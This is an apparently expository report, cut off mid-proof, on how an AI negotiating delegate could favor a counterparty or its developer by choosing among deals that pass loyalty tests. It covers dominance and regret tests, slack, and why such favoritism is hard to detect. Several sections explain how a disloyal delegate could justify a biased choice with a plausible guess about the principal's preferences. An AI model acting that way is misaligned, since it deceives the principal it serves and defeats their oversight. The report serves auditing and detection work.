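# How an AI Negotiating Delegate Can Favor Others When Many Deals Pass the Test, and Whether It Can Be Detected

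## Why several deals can pass the same loyalty test

An AI negotiating delegate is software that bargains on behalf of a person or firm (the *principal*) with another party (the *counterparty*) and can commit the principal to the result. It is now usually a large language model with tools attached. Companies already sell such delegates. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, mention one that negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions for its users over the phone, and another that runs outbound sales for sales representatives.

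Agency law requires a person who acts for someone else, the principal, to act loyally for the principal's benefit, and researchers have begun to hold AI delegates to the same standard. A disloyal delegate uses its position to favor a *beneficiary*: the counterparty, the company that developed the delegate, or the delegate itself. It could do this crudely, by signing a contract the principal had ruled out. It could also do it more subtly, because principals seldom say everything they want. Several different deals can then be defended as serving the principal, and the delegate can pick the one that is best for the beneficiary. Nobody appears to have measured directly how much room this gives delegates to favor a beneficiary in negotiated deals. The existing evidence comes from mathematics, the economic theory of delegation, and studies of shopping agents and human brokers.

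How much room a delegate has to favor others depends first on the loyalty test. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built a benchmark of 1,764 bargaining scenarios in which a simulated principal sets a limit, the worst terms it would accept, and a scripted counterparty bargains with the delegate. A deal fails Liu's loyalty test only if it is worse than the limit. Liu rates how good the other deals are with a separate surplus score, from 0 at the limit to 1 at the best result a faithful delegate could have reached. One of Liu's rule-based delegates averaged a surplus of 0.70. When Liu added a single sentence that revealed the principal's limit, every agreement landed exactly on the limit, so the surplus fell to zero. Revealing the limit breaks a separate confidentiality rule, but the agreements still pass the loyalty test.

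When price is the only open term, a stricter test would allow only one price. Every principal who is buying prefers to pay less, so the test could require the lowest price on offer. Deals with several terms are harder to test, because if a principal hasn't said how much money better service is worth to them, the test has no basis for choosing between a cheaper deal and one with better service.

### What the principal leaves unsaid

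A *utility function* assigns each deal a number, higher for deals the principal likes better. A delegate that knew its principal's utility function could simply maximize it. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, give three reasons why a delegate usually won't know this function. Deals with many attributes are too numerous to value one by one, working out what even a single good is worth can be a hard problem, and users may be uncomfortable stating values as precisely as a program needs. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, add that people can meaningfully compare options on no more than five or six attributes at a time.

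Bonatti, Faella and Sauro (2014), in *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining*, illustrate the difficulty with a girl who wants a software agent to find her a smartphone. She can rank the operating systems, the colors and the brands separately, but not the attributes against each other, because she would give up the better brand for the better system in one comparison and do the reverse in another. She finds that spelling out a complete ranking for the agent takes about as much work as going through the offers herself. They propose that the agent return a short list and let her make the final choice.

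Real delegates have worked from less. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them in an office marketplace. The interviews that briefed the delegates took less than ten minutes, and no delegate went back to its principal for approval before closing a deal. One participant's delegate bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. (Anthropic notes that it does not recommend running delegates this way.)

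A principal's statements, the *elicited priorities*, rule out some utility functions. Hyafil and Boutilier write U for the *feasible utility set*, which contains every utility function consistent with what the principal has said so far. Each further answer shrinks U. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) describes a procedure in which the person compares two options and the program discards every utility function inconsistent with the answer. The method assumes that one true utility function exists and that the person answers without error.

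A delegate could settle the matter by asking questions until only one utility function fits the user's answers, but Braziunas and Boutilier point out that complete elicitation is burdensome and mostly unnecessary for a good decision. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) expresses the trade-off as a formula. A user has n preferences, a language model asks about k of them and guesses the rest, and the user's utility is n − k − B, where B is the number of wrong guesses. Each question lowers utility by as much as a wrong guess does, so a model that can guess fairly well has reason to stop asking. This is sensible for a loyal delegate, but it also gives a disloyal one a respectable reason to guess the remaining preferences itself.

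The feasible utility set may be wide because nobody asked the principal about their preferences, or because the principal has no settled view. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) recounts an experiment in which 48% of subjects favored a full beach clean-up over a cheaper partial one when they chose between the two directly, but only 12% did when they had to name the cost that would make the two equally good.

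### Five deals and a missing weight

Suppose a firm sends a delegate to buy a maintenance contract. Five deals are available, and each has a score from 0 to 100 for price (higher means cheaper) and for service. The firm has said that both matter and that neither should count for less than 30% of the decision. If w is the weight on price, the utility of a deal is

u(deal) = w × price score + (1 − w) × service score, with w between 0.3 and 0.7.

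This is a simple case of additive utility, a weighted sum of separate scores, which Braziunas and Boutilier describe as the usual choice in practice. The feasible utility set U contains one function for each weight in the range. The figures are invented, and everything in the table except the scores and the counterparty's margins is calculated.

| Deal | Price | Service | Utility at w = 0.3 | Utility at w = 0.7 | Weights at which it is best | Maximum regret | Counterparty's margin |
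|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 0.625 to 0.7 | 24.1 | 10 |
| B | 75 | 55 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 11.1 | 14 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 67.0 | 63.0 | 0.419 to 0.5 | 9.0 | 22 |
| D | 35 | 88 | 72.1 | 50.9 | 0.3 to 0.419 | 21.1 | 40 |
| E | 55 | 50 | 51.5 | 53.5 | none | 20.6 | 45 |

The mildest sensible test asks whether the delegate passed over a deal that was better whatever the principal wants. Write X for the set of available deals. A deal y *dominates* a deal x when

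u(y) ≥ u(x) for every u in U, and u(y) > u(x) for at least one u in U.

The deal x is then a *dominated deal*. The *undominated set* is what remains:

ND(X, U) = {x in X : no y in X dominates x}.

Cailloux and Destercke express the same idea by calling an option "necessarily preferred" to a rival when every preference model that fits the person's statements ranks the option at least as high.

B beats E on both price and service, so it beats E at every weight, and so does C. A delegate that signs E therefore fails its principal whatever the firm's true weight is. Each of the other four deals is the best at some weight in the range, so no deal dominates any of them, and a delegate that signs A, B, C or D passes the test.

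*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) uses "undominated" for options that are best under some utility function, while *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) calls those options *possibly optimal* and distinguishes them from undominated ones. The two sets coincide in the five-deal example, but adding a compromise deal F with scores (65, 60) would separate them. F is worth slightly more than B when w is close to 0.3 and slightly more than C when w is close to 0.7, so no deal dominates it. But F is never optimal, because its utility never exceeds 63.5 and the best deal is always worth at least 65. A cautious delegate might still choose F because it is never far behind the best deal, so choosing it is not suspect in itself.

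### Maximum regret and slack

Dominance lets through deals that could turn out very badly. D is excellent for a principal who cares mostly about service and poor for one who cares mostly about price. Hyafil and Boutilier measure this exposure with regret. The regret of a deal under one utility function is the loss from taking that deal instead of the best available one, and the *maximum regret* is the largest such loss over the whole feasible utility set:

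MR(x, U) = max over u in U of [ max over y in X of u(y) − u(x) ].

They describe it as the worst case if an adversary could pick the user's utility function from U. In the example the difference between any two deals changes in a straight line as w changes, so the largest loss always occurs at one end of the range. At w = 0.3 the best deal is D, worth 72.1. At w = 0.7 the best deal is A, worth 72.0. Hence:

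- A loses 72.1 − 48.0 = 24.1 at the low end and nothing at the high end, so its maximum regret is 24.1.
- B loses 11.1 at the low end and 3.0 at the high end: 11.1.
- C loses 5.1 and 9.0: 9.0.
- D loses nothing at the low end and 72.0 − 50.9 = 21.1 at the high end: 21.1.

A *bounded-regret test* passes every deal whose maximum regret is at or below a set tolerance t:

x passes if MR(x, U) ≤ t.

With a tolerance of 12, B and C pass while A and D fail. Unlike dominance, this test depends on how utility is scaled. Doubling every utility value leaves the preferences the same but doubles every regret, so Braziunas and Boutilier fix the scale in advance by giving the best outcome the value 1 and the worst the value 0. In the example, both scores run from 0 to 100 and the weights add up to 1, so a tolerance of 12 means 12 points out of 100.

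The deals that pass whichever test is in use form the *admissible set*, S. The delegate's choice of one deal from S is the *tie-break*, a slightly misleading term because the deals need not be equally good for the principal. Bonatti and colleagues illustrate the difference between being unsure which option is better and being indifferent with a man choosing between a shared piano class with one teacher and private lessons with another. Asked which he prefers, he would say he won't know until he has tried both, whereas someone who was indifferent would toss a coin. A bad tie-break can leave the principal worse off, and how much worse depends on the true weight.

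It can also be worth something to somebody else. If g(x) is the beneficiary's gain from deal x, then

slack = max over x in S of g(x) − min over x in S of g(x).

If the counterparty is the beneficiary and its margin is the gain, then under the dominance test S is {A, B, C, D}, the margins run from 10 to 40, and the slack is 30. Even with only two terms and one unknown weight, a disloyal delegate could quadruple the counterparty's margin by its choice among the deals that pass this test. Under bounded regret with a tolerance of 12, S is {B, C} and the slack is 22 − 14 = 8.

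The tolerance has to be chosen carefully. Below 9.0 no deal passes, and between 9.0 and 11.1 only C does, which removes the slack. At 21, B, C and E pass. E passes because it is mediocre at every weight, which keeps its maximum regret at 20.6, slightly below D's. The slack is then 45 − 14 = 31, more than under dominance, even though no principal in the feasible range should want E. A tester who sets a loose tolerance should remove the dominated deals first.

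Asking the principal more questions can give the delegate more room under a maximum-regret test if the tolerance stays fixed. Suppose the delegate asks the firm to choose between C and D, and the firm prefers C. Only weights of about 0.419 and above fit that answer. C now dominates D, and the slack under the dominance test falls from 30 to 12. But A's maximum regret also falls, from 24.1 to 10.7, because the answer rules out the weights at which A did worst. At a tolerance of 12, the admissible set therefore grows from {B, C} to {A, B, C}, and the slack rises from 8 to 12. To benefit from the answer under this test, the tester also has to lower the tolerance. At a tolerance of 5, only B would pass.

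These quantities also depend on which deals count as available. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) warns that a regret bound for one set of options does not generally carry over to another. This matters in a negotiation because the delegate partly determines what the counterparty offers. If the delegate never explores B or C and brings back only A and D, then D has the smaller maximum regret and looks like the careful choice. Liu can compute the best reachable outcome because a script fixes what the counterparty will accept, but an ordinary principal sees only the signed deal and perhaps the transcript.

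### Why one choice of D proves nothing

Suppose the delegate signs D. The counterparty earns 40, four times what it would have earned on A. The delegate can explain that it thought the firm cared more about service, so it set the weight on price at 0.35, where D is the best deal. Nothing the firm has said contradicts this. D is the best deal for every weight from 0.3 to 0.419, about 30% of the range, so if honest delegates spread their guesses evenly over the range, roughly three in ten would sign D. A small change in the guess can also change the deal. An honest delegate that guesses 0.41 signs D, while one that guesses 0.43 signs C, which gives the counterparty 18 points less.

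In *A Model of Justification*, Ridout (2020) formally models people who exploit this kind of ambiguity. Her decision maker has a true preference but feels bound to choose something that a good and reasonable person might also have chosen. He therefore picks his favorite among the options that at least one justifiable preference ranks first. If the feasible weights replace the justifiable preferences and the counterparty's margin replaces his true preference, he picks D. He does not pick E, although it pays the counterparty more, because no feasible weight ranks it first.

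Ridout applies the model to an experiment that Snyder and colleagues published in 1979. Subjects chose between two rooms showing movies, one empty and one with a person in a wheelchair. They typically chose the empty room when the rooms showed different movies, but not when both showed the same one. Any one subject who sat alone could say that he preferred that movie, and it might well have been true. The experimenters could detect the pattern only because they varied whether subjects had that excuse. The subjects were human, so the experiment doesn't show how often an AI delegate does the same.

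Disloyalty is in any case only one explanation for D. Another is incompetence. A delegate may misread its instructions, or it may understand them perfectly well and give way. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes how habits that language models bring to conversation turn, in bargaining, into too much accommodation and a liking for agreement even on poor terms. Li and Shi call one form of this capitulation. In their used-car example the seller has told the delegate that the least she would accept is 12,000 dollars. The buyer offers 11,500 and threatens to walk away, and the delegate says yes. It has no stake in the buyer's welfare; it folds under pressure. (That deal breaks an explicit limit, so a test would catch it. A delegate that folds from B to D breaks no limit.)

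Principals may not notice incompetence of this sort. Anthropic ran parallel versions of its marketplace in which some participants were represented by its strongest model at the time and others by its smallest. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. If losses from weak bargaining go unnoticed, losses of the same size from disloyalty probably would too.

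The remaining explanation is an innocent default taste. The delegate is loyal and skilled, but where the principal is silent, it relies on its own view of what is good, for instance that service is worth paying for. The best evidence that such tastes can look like corruption comes from human advisers. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, studied a large sample of Canadian financial advisers, who put their clients into expensive, actively managed funds and traded often. The advisers typically invested their own money the same way and earned similarly poor net returns of about −3% a year, even though their treatment of clients could look like a pursuit of commissions. In an earlier version of the paper, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero concluded that much of the advice was well-meaning but misguided. Whether AI delegates have comparable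 tastes in negotiation would have to be tested separately, though it would be odd if a model trained on human text had none.

A longer record of deals is not enough to tell these explanations apart. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied how to infer what a human wants from what the human does. They split behavior into a goal and a planner, the process that turns the goal into actions, and proved that for any behavior and any goal, some planner produces that behavior from that goal. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because reversing both the goal and the planner gives the same behavior at nearly the same complexity. They conclude that the observer needs an assumption that observation alone cannot supply. Applied to delegates, this means that a series of deals like D could come from a skilled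 delegate working for the counterparty or an incompetent one working for the principal.

When the suspected beneficiary is the developer, who takes no part in the negotiation, an auditor can fairly assume that a merely clumsy delegate's errors don't depend on who profits. That assumption is much weaker when the suspected beneficiary is the counterparty, because a delegate that gives in under pressure will drift toward deals with high margins for the counterparty even if it has no loyalty to them.

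## How many deals pass: results from mathematics

In the five-deal example, four deals passed the dominance test. A real negotiation can have thousands of possible deals and more than two *issues*, the features a principal cares about and can score, such as price, service or delivery time. Probability theory can predict how many deals pass as the numbers of deals and issues grow. Its results concern random points, so they apply to deals only as far as the assumptions about the scores hold. Nobody has checked them against recorded negotiations.

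### Deals with independent scores

Suppose n deals are available, each with a score on d issues, and the principal has said only that higher scores are better. One deal then dominates another if it scores at least as high on every issue and higher on at least one. Suppose also that the scores are independent, so that knowing a deal's price does not help anyone predict its service. Write E(n, d) for the expected number of undominated deals. With one issue only the best deal survives, and every further issue builds on the one before:

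E(n, 1) = 1

E(n, d) = E(1, d − 1)/1 + E(2, d − 1)/2 + … + E(n, d − 1)/n.

To see why, sort the deals by their score on the last issue, best first. Only the k − 1 deals ahead of the deal in position k can dominate it, since the deals behind it score lower on that issue. It therefore survives if it is undominated among the first k deals on the other d − 1 issues. On average, E(k, d − 1) of those k deals are undominated on these issues, and because the scores are independent, each of the k is equally likely to be one of them. The deal in position k therefore survives with probability E(k, d − 1)/k, and adding these probabilities over all positions gives the expected number of survivors. Hwang and Tsai (2018) set out both the sorting step and the sum in *Multivariate records based on dominance*.

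With two issues, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 5.2 for 100 deals. Putting these sums back into the formula gives the values for three issues, and repeating the step gives the values for each further issue.

| Deals available | 2 issues | 3 issues | 5 issues | 10 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 14.3 | 44 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 28.8 | 157 | 765 |

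These are averages. With 100 deals and two issues, the standard deviation is about 1.9, so finding three to seven undominated deals would not be unusual.

For a fixed number of issues d, E(n, d) grows slowly with the number of deals n, like (ln n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!, where ln is the natural logarithm. This formula is accurate only for enormous n. For 100 deals and five issues it gives 19 instead of 44, so a tester should use the recursion.

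The number of issues affects the share of deals that pass much more than the number of deals does. The chance that one random deal beats another on all d issues is 1 in 2^d, and n deals form n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the expected number of dominated deals is at most n(n − 1)/2^d. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that almost no deals are dominated once the number of issues is well above 2.885 × ln n, which is about 13 for 100 deals and 20 for 1,000. If a contract has twenty separately scored issues and the principal has said nothing about their relative importance, a delegate could choose at random among 100 such deals and almost certainly pass the dominance test.

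Dominance depends only on which deal ranks higher on each issue, so any continuous distribution of scores, even or uneven, gives the same counts as long as the issues are independent. *Multi-criteria Similarity-based Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (Hsiao, Xu and colleagues, 2015) shows that the same logarithmic growth holds for correlated scores, provided that every combination of scores remains possible, including combinations close to the best score on every issue. That condition is doubtful in bargaining, because a counterparty seldom offers the lowest price together with the best service.

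### When a gain on one issue costs another

A simple way to model this conflict is to give the counterparty a limited amount to concede. Each deal has non-negative scores that add up to at most 1, so a deal with 0.8 on price can have at most 0.2 on service. Geometrically, the deals fill a *simplex*, which for two issues is a triangle. Its sloping side is the frontier, where the counterparty has conceded everything it can. If n deals fall at random in the simplex, the expected number of undominated ones, from the formula Hwang and Tsai give for maxima (their word for undominated points), is approximately

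Σ (−1)^j × C(d − 1, j) × Γ((j + 1)/d) × n^((d−1−j)/d), summed over j from 0 to d − 1.

Here C(d − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from d − 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For two issues the sum is about 1.77√n − 1. All the terms are needed, because with 100 deals and five issues the first term alone is 183, which is more than the total number of deals.

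| Deals available | 2 issues | 3 issues | 5 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.7 | 46 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 242 | 717 |

The counts are much higher than for independent scores because deals near the frontier are rarely dominated. If a deal's scores add up to 1 − t, the deals that could dominate it occupy a fraction t^d of the simplex. The deal will probably be undominated if the expected number of the n deals in that region is below one, which requires t to be below roughly n^(−1/d). A layer of that thickness along the frontier holds on the order of n^((d−1)/d) deals, so the count grows as a power of n rather than as a power of log n, as it does for independent scores.

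*Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (Hsiao, Xu and colleagues, 2011) derives the same power of n when the frontier is a smooth curve rather than flat, whether it bulges outward or inward. The result holds along any stretch where a gain on one issue requires a loss on another. In the limiting case where the parties discuss only deals on the frontier itself, as when they divide a fixed sum, no deal dominates any other and all n pass.

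Many contracts are also packages of optional clauses, so the number of deals explodes with the number of clauses. Twenty yes-or-no clauses make 2^20 packages, over a million. Goyal and Rademacher (2011), in *Lower Bounds for the Average and Smoothed Number of Pareto Optima*, study packages in which each clause adds an independent random amount to the score on each issue, as likely to be negative as positive. With m clauses and d issues, they prove that the expected number of undominated packages is at least

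[C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, d − 1)] / 2^(d−1).

For twenty clauses, this gives at least 48 packages with three issues and at least 315 with five. These are tiny shares of the million possible packages, but more than most principals would want to read. In the worst case, all million are undominated. Suppose the clauses improve service by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each worsens the price by the same amount. Then every package has a different service score, and a package with better service always has a worse price.

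### What a principal's statements remove

So far the principal has said nothing about how the issues compare. When utility is a weighted sum of the scores (a *linear* utility), as in the five-deal example, each statement or answer rules out some weights. The remaining weights form a region with flat sides and a finite number of corners, called the *extreme weights*.

A tester needs to check only the extreme weights, because the difference in utility between two deals changes linearly with the weights. If deal y is at least as good as deal x at every extreme weight, it is at least as good at every weight in between. The tester can therefore replace each deal's scores with its utilities at the extreme weights and apply ordinary dominance to those. In the five-deal example, the extreme weights on price were 0.3 and 0.7, so the two utility columns in the table are the new scores. If the firm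 also said that price matters at least as much as service, the extreme weights would become 0.5 and 0.7, B would dominate C and D, and only A and B would pass.

When the principal has said nothing about the weights, each extreme weighting puts all the weight on one issue, so the new scores are the same as the old ones. Assuming linear utility therefore removes no deals from the undominated set until the principal also says something about the weights.

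How much a statement removes depends on whether the issues conflict. Suppose again that there are two issues and the statement is that the weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose also that scores on the two issues are independent, and that a deal falls short of the perfect score of 1 by a on price and by b on service. Before the statement, the deals that would dominate it fill a fraction ab of the square of possible scores. If its price is unbeatable, a = 0 and nothing can dominate it, even if its service is terrible. The statement enlarges the fraction to ab + (3/14)(a² + b²), provided the deal is not far from perfect on both issues, so a deal with an unbeatable price and poor service can now fail. Integrating over the square gives the expected number of undominated deals. Before the statement it is 5.2 when 100 deals are available and 7.5 when 1,000 are. After the statement it is 1.65 in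 both cases.

In the triangle, the same statement reduces the count much less. It enlarges the region that dominates a typical deal by a factor of 2.5, and the expected number of deals that pass falls only from 16.7 to about 11 for 100 deals and from 55 to about 35 for 1,000. For large n, the count is proportional to the square root of the width of the weight range, so the principal has to narrow the range to a quarter of its width to halve the count.

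With many issues and many answers, the region of weights can have too many corners to list. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* instead tests dominance with a linear program. The program looks for a way to add up the principal's earlier answers, each counted zero or more times, so that they imply y is at least as good as x. The paper's software ran such tests on millions of six-issue options in seconds. Mistaken answers are a bigger worry than computing time, because even one can exclude the principal's true weights and let a bad deal dominate a good one. The paper allows for an error margin in each answer but notes that errors can build up when the program combines many answers.

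### Deals that no weighting would choose

A tester might want a stricter screen that passes a deal only if it is the best one for some set of weights. This would remove many of the undominated deals. For independently drawn deals whose scores satisfy the same proviso as before, Hsiao and colleagues prove that, for large n, the expected share of undominated deals that no linear weighting selects lies between

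(d − 1)/(4d − 2) and 1 − d!/d^d.

With two issues, linear weightings miss between 17% and 50% of the undominated points. With five, the range is 22% to 96%, so the upper limit soon becomes uninformative. In their 2011 simulations with two issues, Hsiao and colleagues found that linear weightings missed about 30% of these points. In the 2015 paper's simulations, with two to seven issues, the missed share rose with the number of issues.

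The share should be larger still in the triangle. A deal near the price corner is best when the weight on price is clearly above one half, and a deal near the service corner is best when it is clearly below. Deals in the middle of the frontier are undominated, but they can be best only when the weight is very close to one half, if at all.

The stricter screen can therefore remove most of a disloyal delegate's options, but it can also reject the deal a loyal delegate should have chosen. Suppose three deals have price and service scores of (90, 10), (10, 90) and (45, 45). Whatever the weights, one of the first two has a weighted average of at least 50, so the balanced deal, at 45, is never best. Yet a firm that needs both a tolerable price and tolerable service, and whose satisfaction depends only on the lower score, would choose the balanced deal. Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023), in *RIGA*,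 give a similar example in which a weighted sum can select only two of the undominated solutions, while a utility function that rewards balance selects better compromises between them.

The screen is legitimate if the principal trades the issues at a constant rate and the delegate's job was to pick the best deal for its best guess of the weights. A constant rate alone is not enough, because a cautious delegate might still reasonably choose a compromise like deal F, the one added to the five-deal example. The tester also has to fix how the scores are measured, because rescaling them can change which deals are best for some weighting. This can happen if the price score is rescaled because each further price cut is worth less to the firm than the last. Such rescaling does not change which deals dominate others on the original issues.

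Even when utility is not linear, the screen is safe in one situation, when the principal can combine deals. Suppose the firm can put half its machines under the first contract and half under the second, and that this gives it scores of (50, 50). The split beats the balanced deal on both issues. More generally, if no weighting selects a deal, some mixture of the other deals beats it on every issue, so a principal who can buy that mixture has no reason to take the deal.

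The heart transplant paper gives some evidence on how often people's preferences are linear enough. It asked 26 participants to compare outcomes of transplant policies on six issues, fitted a linear utility to each person's answers, and tested it on ten further comparisons. The linear utility predicted 75.8% of them correctly, or 91.2% if mismatches didn't count as errors when the fitted utilities were within 0.1 of each other. For the 13 participants who had explained their choices in writing, language models that read the explanations predicted at most 79.2% correctly, against 82.3% for the linear utility. A linear utility is a reasonable approximation, at least for these people and these issues. But it gets about a quarter of ordinary comparisons wrong, so a tester shouldn't treat a deal as disloyal just because no linear weighting selects it.

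### Choosing a tolerance for regret

Under the bounded-regret test, the tolerance determines how many deals pass. In *UCP-Networks*, Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001) show how to compute maximum regret when the principal's statements put linear constraints on the weights. For each ordered pair of options, a linear program finds the largest possible loss from choosing the first instead of the second. Their procedure recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret and keeps asking questions until that regret falls below a threshold or no remaining question is worth answering.

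That smallest maximum regret is also the lowest tolerance at which any deal passes, and it can be high. In one example, the triangle is on a scale of 0 to 100, the weight on price is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the counterparty offers the two extreme deals, (100, 0) and (0, 100), along with 1,000 random deals from the triangle. At each extreme weight, one of the two extreme deals is worth exactly 70, so the best deal is worth at least 70. Any deal's utilities at the two extreme weights add up to its price score plus its service score, which is at most 100 in the triangle. At least one of those utilities is therefore 50 or less, so the deal's maximum regret is at least 20.

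So no deal passes at a tolerance below 20. From 20 to 40 points, the expected number of random deals that pass at a tolerance of t is (t − 20)²:

| Tolerance | Random deals that pass, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0 |
| 22 | 4 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 30 | 100 |
| 40 | 400 |

Raising the tolerance from 25 to 30 quadruples the number of passing deals. Most of the deals that pass at 30 are dominated, since only about 35 of the 1,000 deals are undominated.

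In the triangle, as in the five-deal example, a fixed tolerance can let more deals pass after the principal gives more information. If the principal narrows the weight range to between 0.4 and 0.6, the smallest possible maximum regret falls from 20 to 10. At a tolerance of 20, about 200 random deals now pass, where none did before. Recalculating the tolerance after every answer, so that it stays a few points above the smallest maximum regret of any available deal, avoids this problem.

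A low maximum regret can also make the delegate seem to know its principal better than it does. Suppose the available deals are (70, 70) and (60, 65). The first has a maximum regret of zero for any weights, even if nobody has asked the principal a single question. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, zero regret means only that one option is at least as good as every other under all the remaining weights. Adding a third deal, (95, 50), changes neither the principal's wishes nor the delegate's knowledge of them, but at a weight of 0.7 on price the first deal is now 11.5 points worse than the best one.

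A guarantee about the utility function itself takes more work. The heart transplant paper aims for one by asking people to compare hypothetical outcomes, including ones no current policy could produce, until little uncertainty about their weights remains. The fitted utility then also applies to new options. This process took an average of about 40 questions per person, and people who gave up did so after about eight. A delegate that stops as soon as regret is low on the current deals saves its principal most of that effort, but it can't safely reuse the result when the counterparty makes a new kind of offer.

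### Why the number of deals says little about slack

Slack can be large even when few deals pass, and small even when many do. If only two deals pass but one pays the counterparty four times as much as the other, a disloyal delegate has plenty of room to favor the counterparty. It has almost no room if the passing deals are a thousand versions of the same contract that trade a cent of price for a minute of response time.

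In the triangle, the number of undominated deals can grow much faster than the slack. Going from 100 to 1,000 random deals more than triples the expected number of undominated ones, from 16.7 to 55. But the new deals mostly fill gaps along a frontier that the old ones already spanned. The average distance between the highest and lowest price scores among undominated deals grows only from about 87 points to about 96. If the counterparty earns a fixed amount for every point of price the principal gives up, the slack under the dominance test grows by about a tenth.

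## What a disloyal delegate can take: results from the theory of delegation

Slack measures what a beneficiary can gain from a tie-break, but not what the principal loses. If the firm in the five-deal example would put a weight of 0.6 on price after thinking about it long enough, then B is its best deal.

| Deal | Utility at w = 0.6 | Loss compared with B | Counterparty's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
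| A | 66.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| B | 67.0 | 0 | 14 |
| C | 64.0 | 3.0 | 22 |
| D | 56.2 | 10.8 | 40 |
| E | 53.0 | 14.0 | 45 |

Under the dominance test, a delegate that favors the counterparty signs D, and the firm loses 10.8 points. With a regret tolerance of 12, only B and C pass, so the worst deal a disloyal delegate can sign is C, which loses the firm 3 points.

An honest delegate would cause part of this loss too, because it doesn't know the weight either. If it guesses evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 and signs the best deal for its guess, the firm loses 4.0 points on average. Disloyalty therefore adds 6.8 points to the loss under the dominance test. If the honest delegate may sign only B or C, it picks C half the time and the firm loses 1.5 points on average, so disloyalty adds 1.5 points.

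The tolerance caps the loss on each deal but not the total loss. If the firm signs fifty such contracts and gets C every time, it loses 150 points, about as much as it would lose on fourteen contracts signed at D. If the firm instead limited the sum of the maximum regrets over a year, an honest delegate would use up the allowance faster than a disloyal one. Every deal in the example adds at least 9.0 to that sum, and B, the best deal, adds 11.1, while C adds 9.0.

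### Choosing from a permitted set

Economists analyze this kind of loss with a model of *delegated choice*. The principal first announces which options it will accept. The delegate then sees which options are available and picks its favorite among the acceptable ones. The principal cannot pay the delegate for choosing well. In *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), Hajiaghayi and Shin trace the idea to Bengt Holmström's 1978 doctoral thesis. The first version with a list of separate options is *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* by Armstrong and Vickers (2008). *Econometrica* published an expanded version in 2010.

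In this report's terms, the principal's announcement is the loyalty test, the available deals that satisfy it are the admissible set, and the delegate's favorite among them is the deal that the disloyal tie-break picks. The model differs from the firm's situation in three ways. Armstrong and Vickers assume that the principal can verify what the chosen deal is worth to both sides, whereas the firm has not settled on a weight and rarely sees the counterparty's margin. Their principal also judges the chosen deal alone, because it never learns what else was available, while the dominance and regret tests compare deals with each other and so need the whole list. Finally, the delegate in the model always serves itself, so the results show what a fully disloyal delegate could take but don't predict what an ordinary one does.

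Armstrong and Vickers prove that a principal does better by forbidding some of the deals that are better than no deal whenever the delegate sometimes has a choice. The five-deal example shows why. Suppose the firm knows that its weight is 0.6 and that having no contract is worth 50 points, so D, at 56.2, is better than no contract. Suppose also that the counterparty sometimes offers only D and sometimes both C and D, and only the delegate knows which. If the firm permits D, it gets 56.2 either way. If it forbids D, it gets 64 when C is available and 50 when C is not. Forbidding D is the better policy if C is available more than 44% of the time.

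How strict should the rule be? Write v for the principal's payoff from a deal, with no deal worth zero, and g for the delegate's gain. If the principal cares only about its own payoff, the best rule permits a deal when

v ≥ r(g),

where the bar r(g) starts at zero and rises with g. At the bar, the principal is indifferent between this deal and the one the delegate would pick if the rule forbade it. Forbidding a deal with a higher g makes room for a wider range of alternatives, so the bar for it is higher. The equation that Armstrong and Vickers derive has a short solution in one simple case. Let the number of available deals follow a Poisson distribution with average m. Let v vary evenly between −1 and 1 and g evenly between 0 and 1, all independently. Then

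r(g) = m × g / (4 + m × g).

A deal that gives the delegate its maximum gain of 1 must be worth at least 0.5 to the principal when four deals are available on average, and at least 0.75 when twelve are. Armstrong and Vickers prove under fairly mild conditions that the permitted share of deals shrinks as the delegate gets more deals to choose from. So a principal whose delegate can choose among thousands of packages should set a stricter rule, provided the principal can observe g.

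A question about merger policy led them to the model. Firms choose which merger to propose, and they propose the most profitable one. A competition authority that cares about the total welfare of firms and consumers can therefore achieve more of it by approving only mergers that don't hurt consumers than by approving every merger that raises total welfare, even though the stricter rule blocks some good mergers.

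### How much a simple rule can protect

If the principal knows the probability distribution of each deal's payoff and the payoffs are independent, it can get at least half of what it would get by choosing for itself, just by setting the right minimum on its own payoff. Hajiaghayi and Shin summarize this 2018 result by Jon and Robert Kleinberg.

The proof is short. Set the bar z so that at least one deal clears it with probability one half. Whenever any deal clears it, the principal gets at least z, which contributes z/2 to its expected payoff. If deal i is the only one that clears the bar, the delegate has to propose it, and the principal gets the full excess vᵢ − z. No other deal clears the bar with probability at least one half, so the expected payoff is at least

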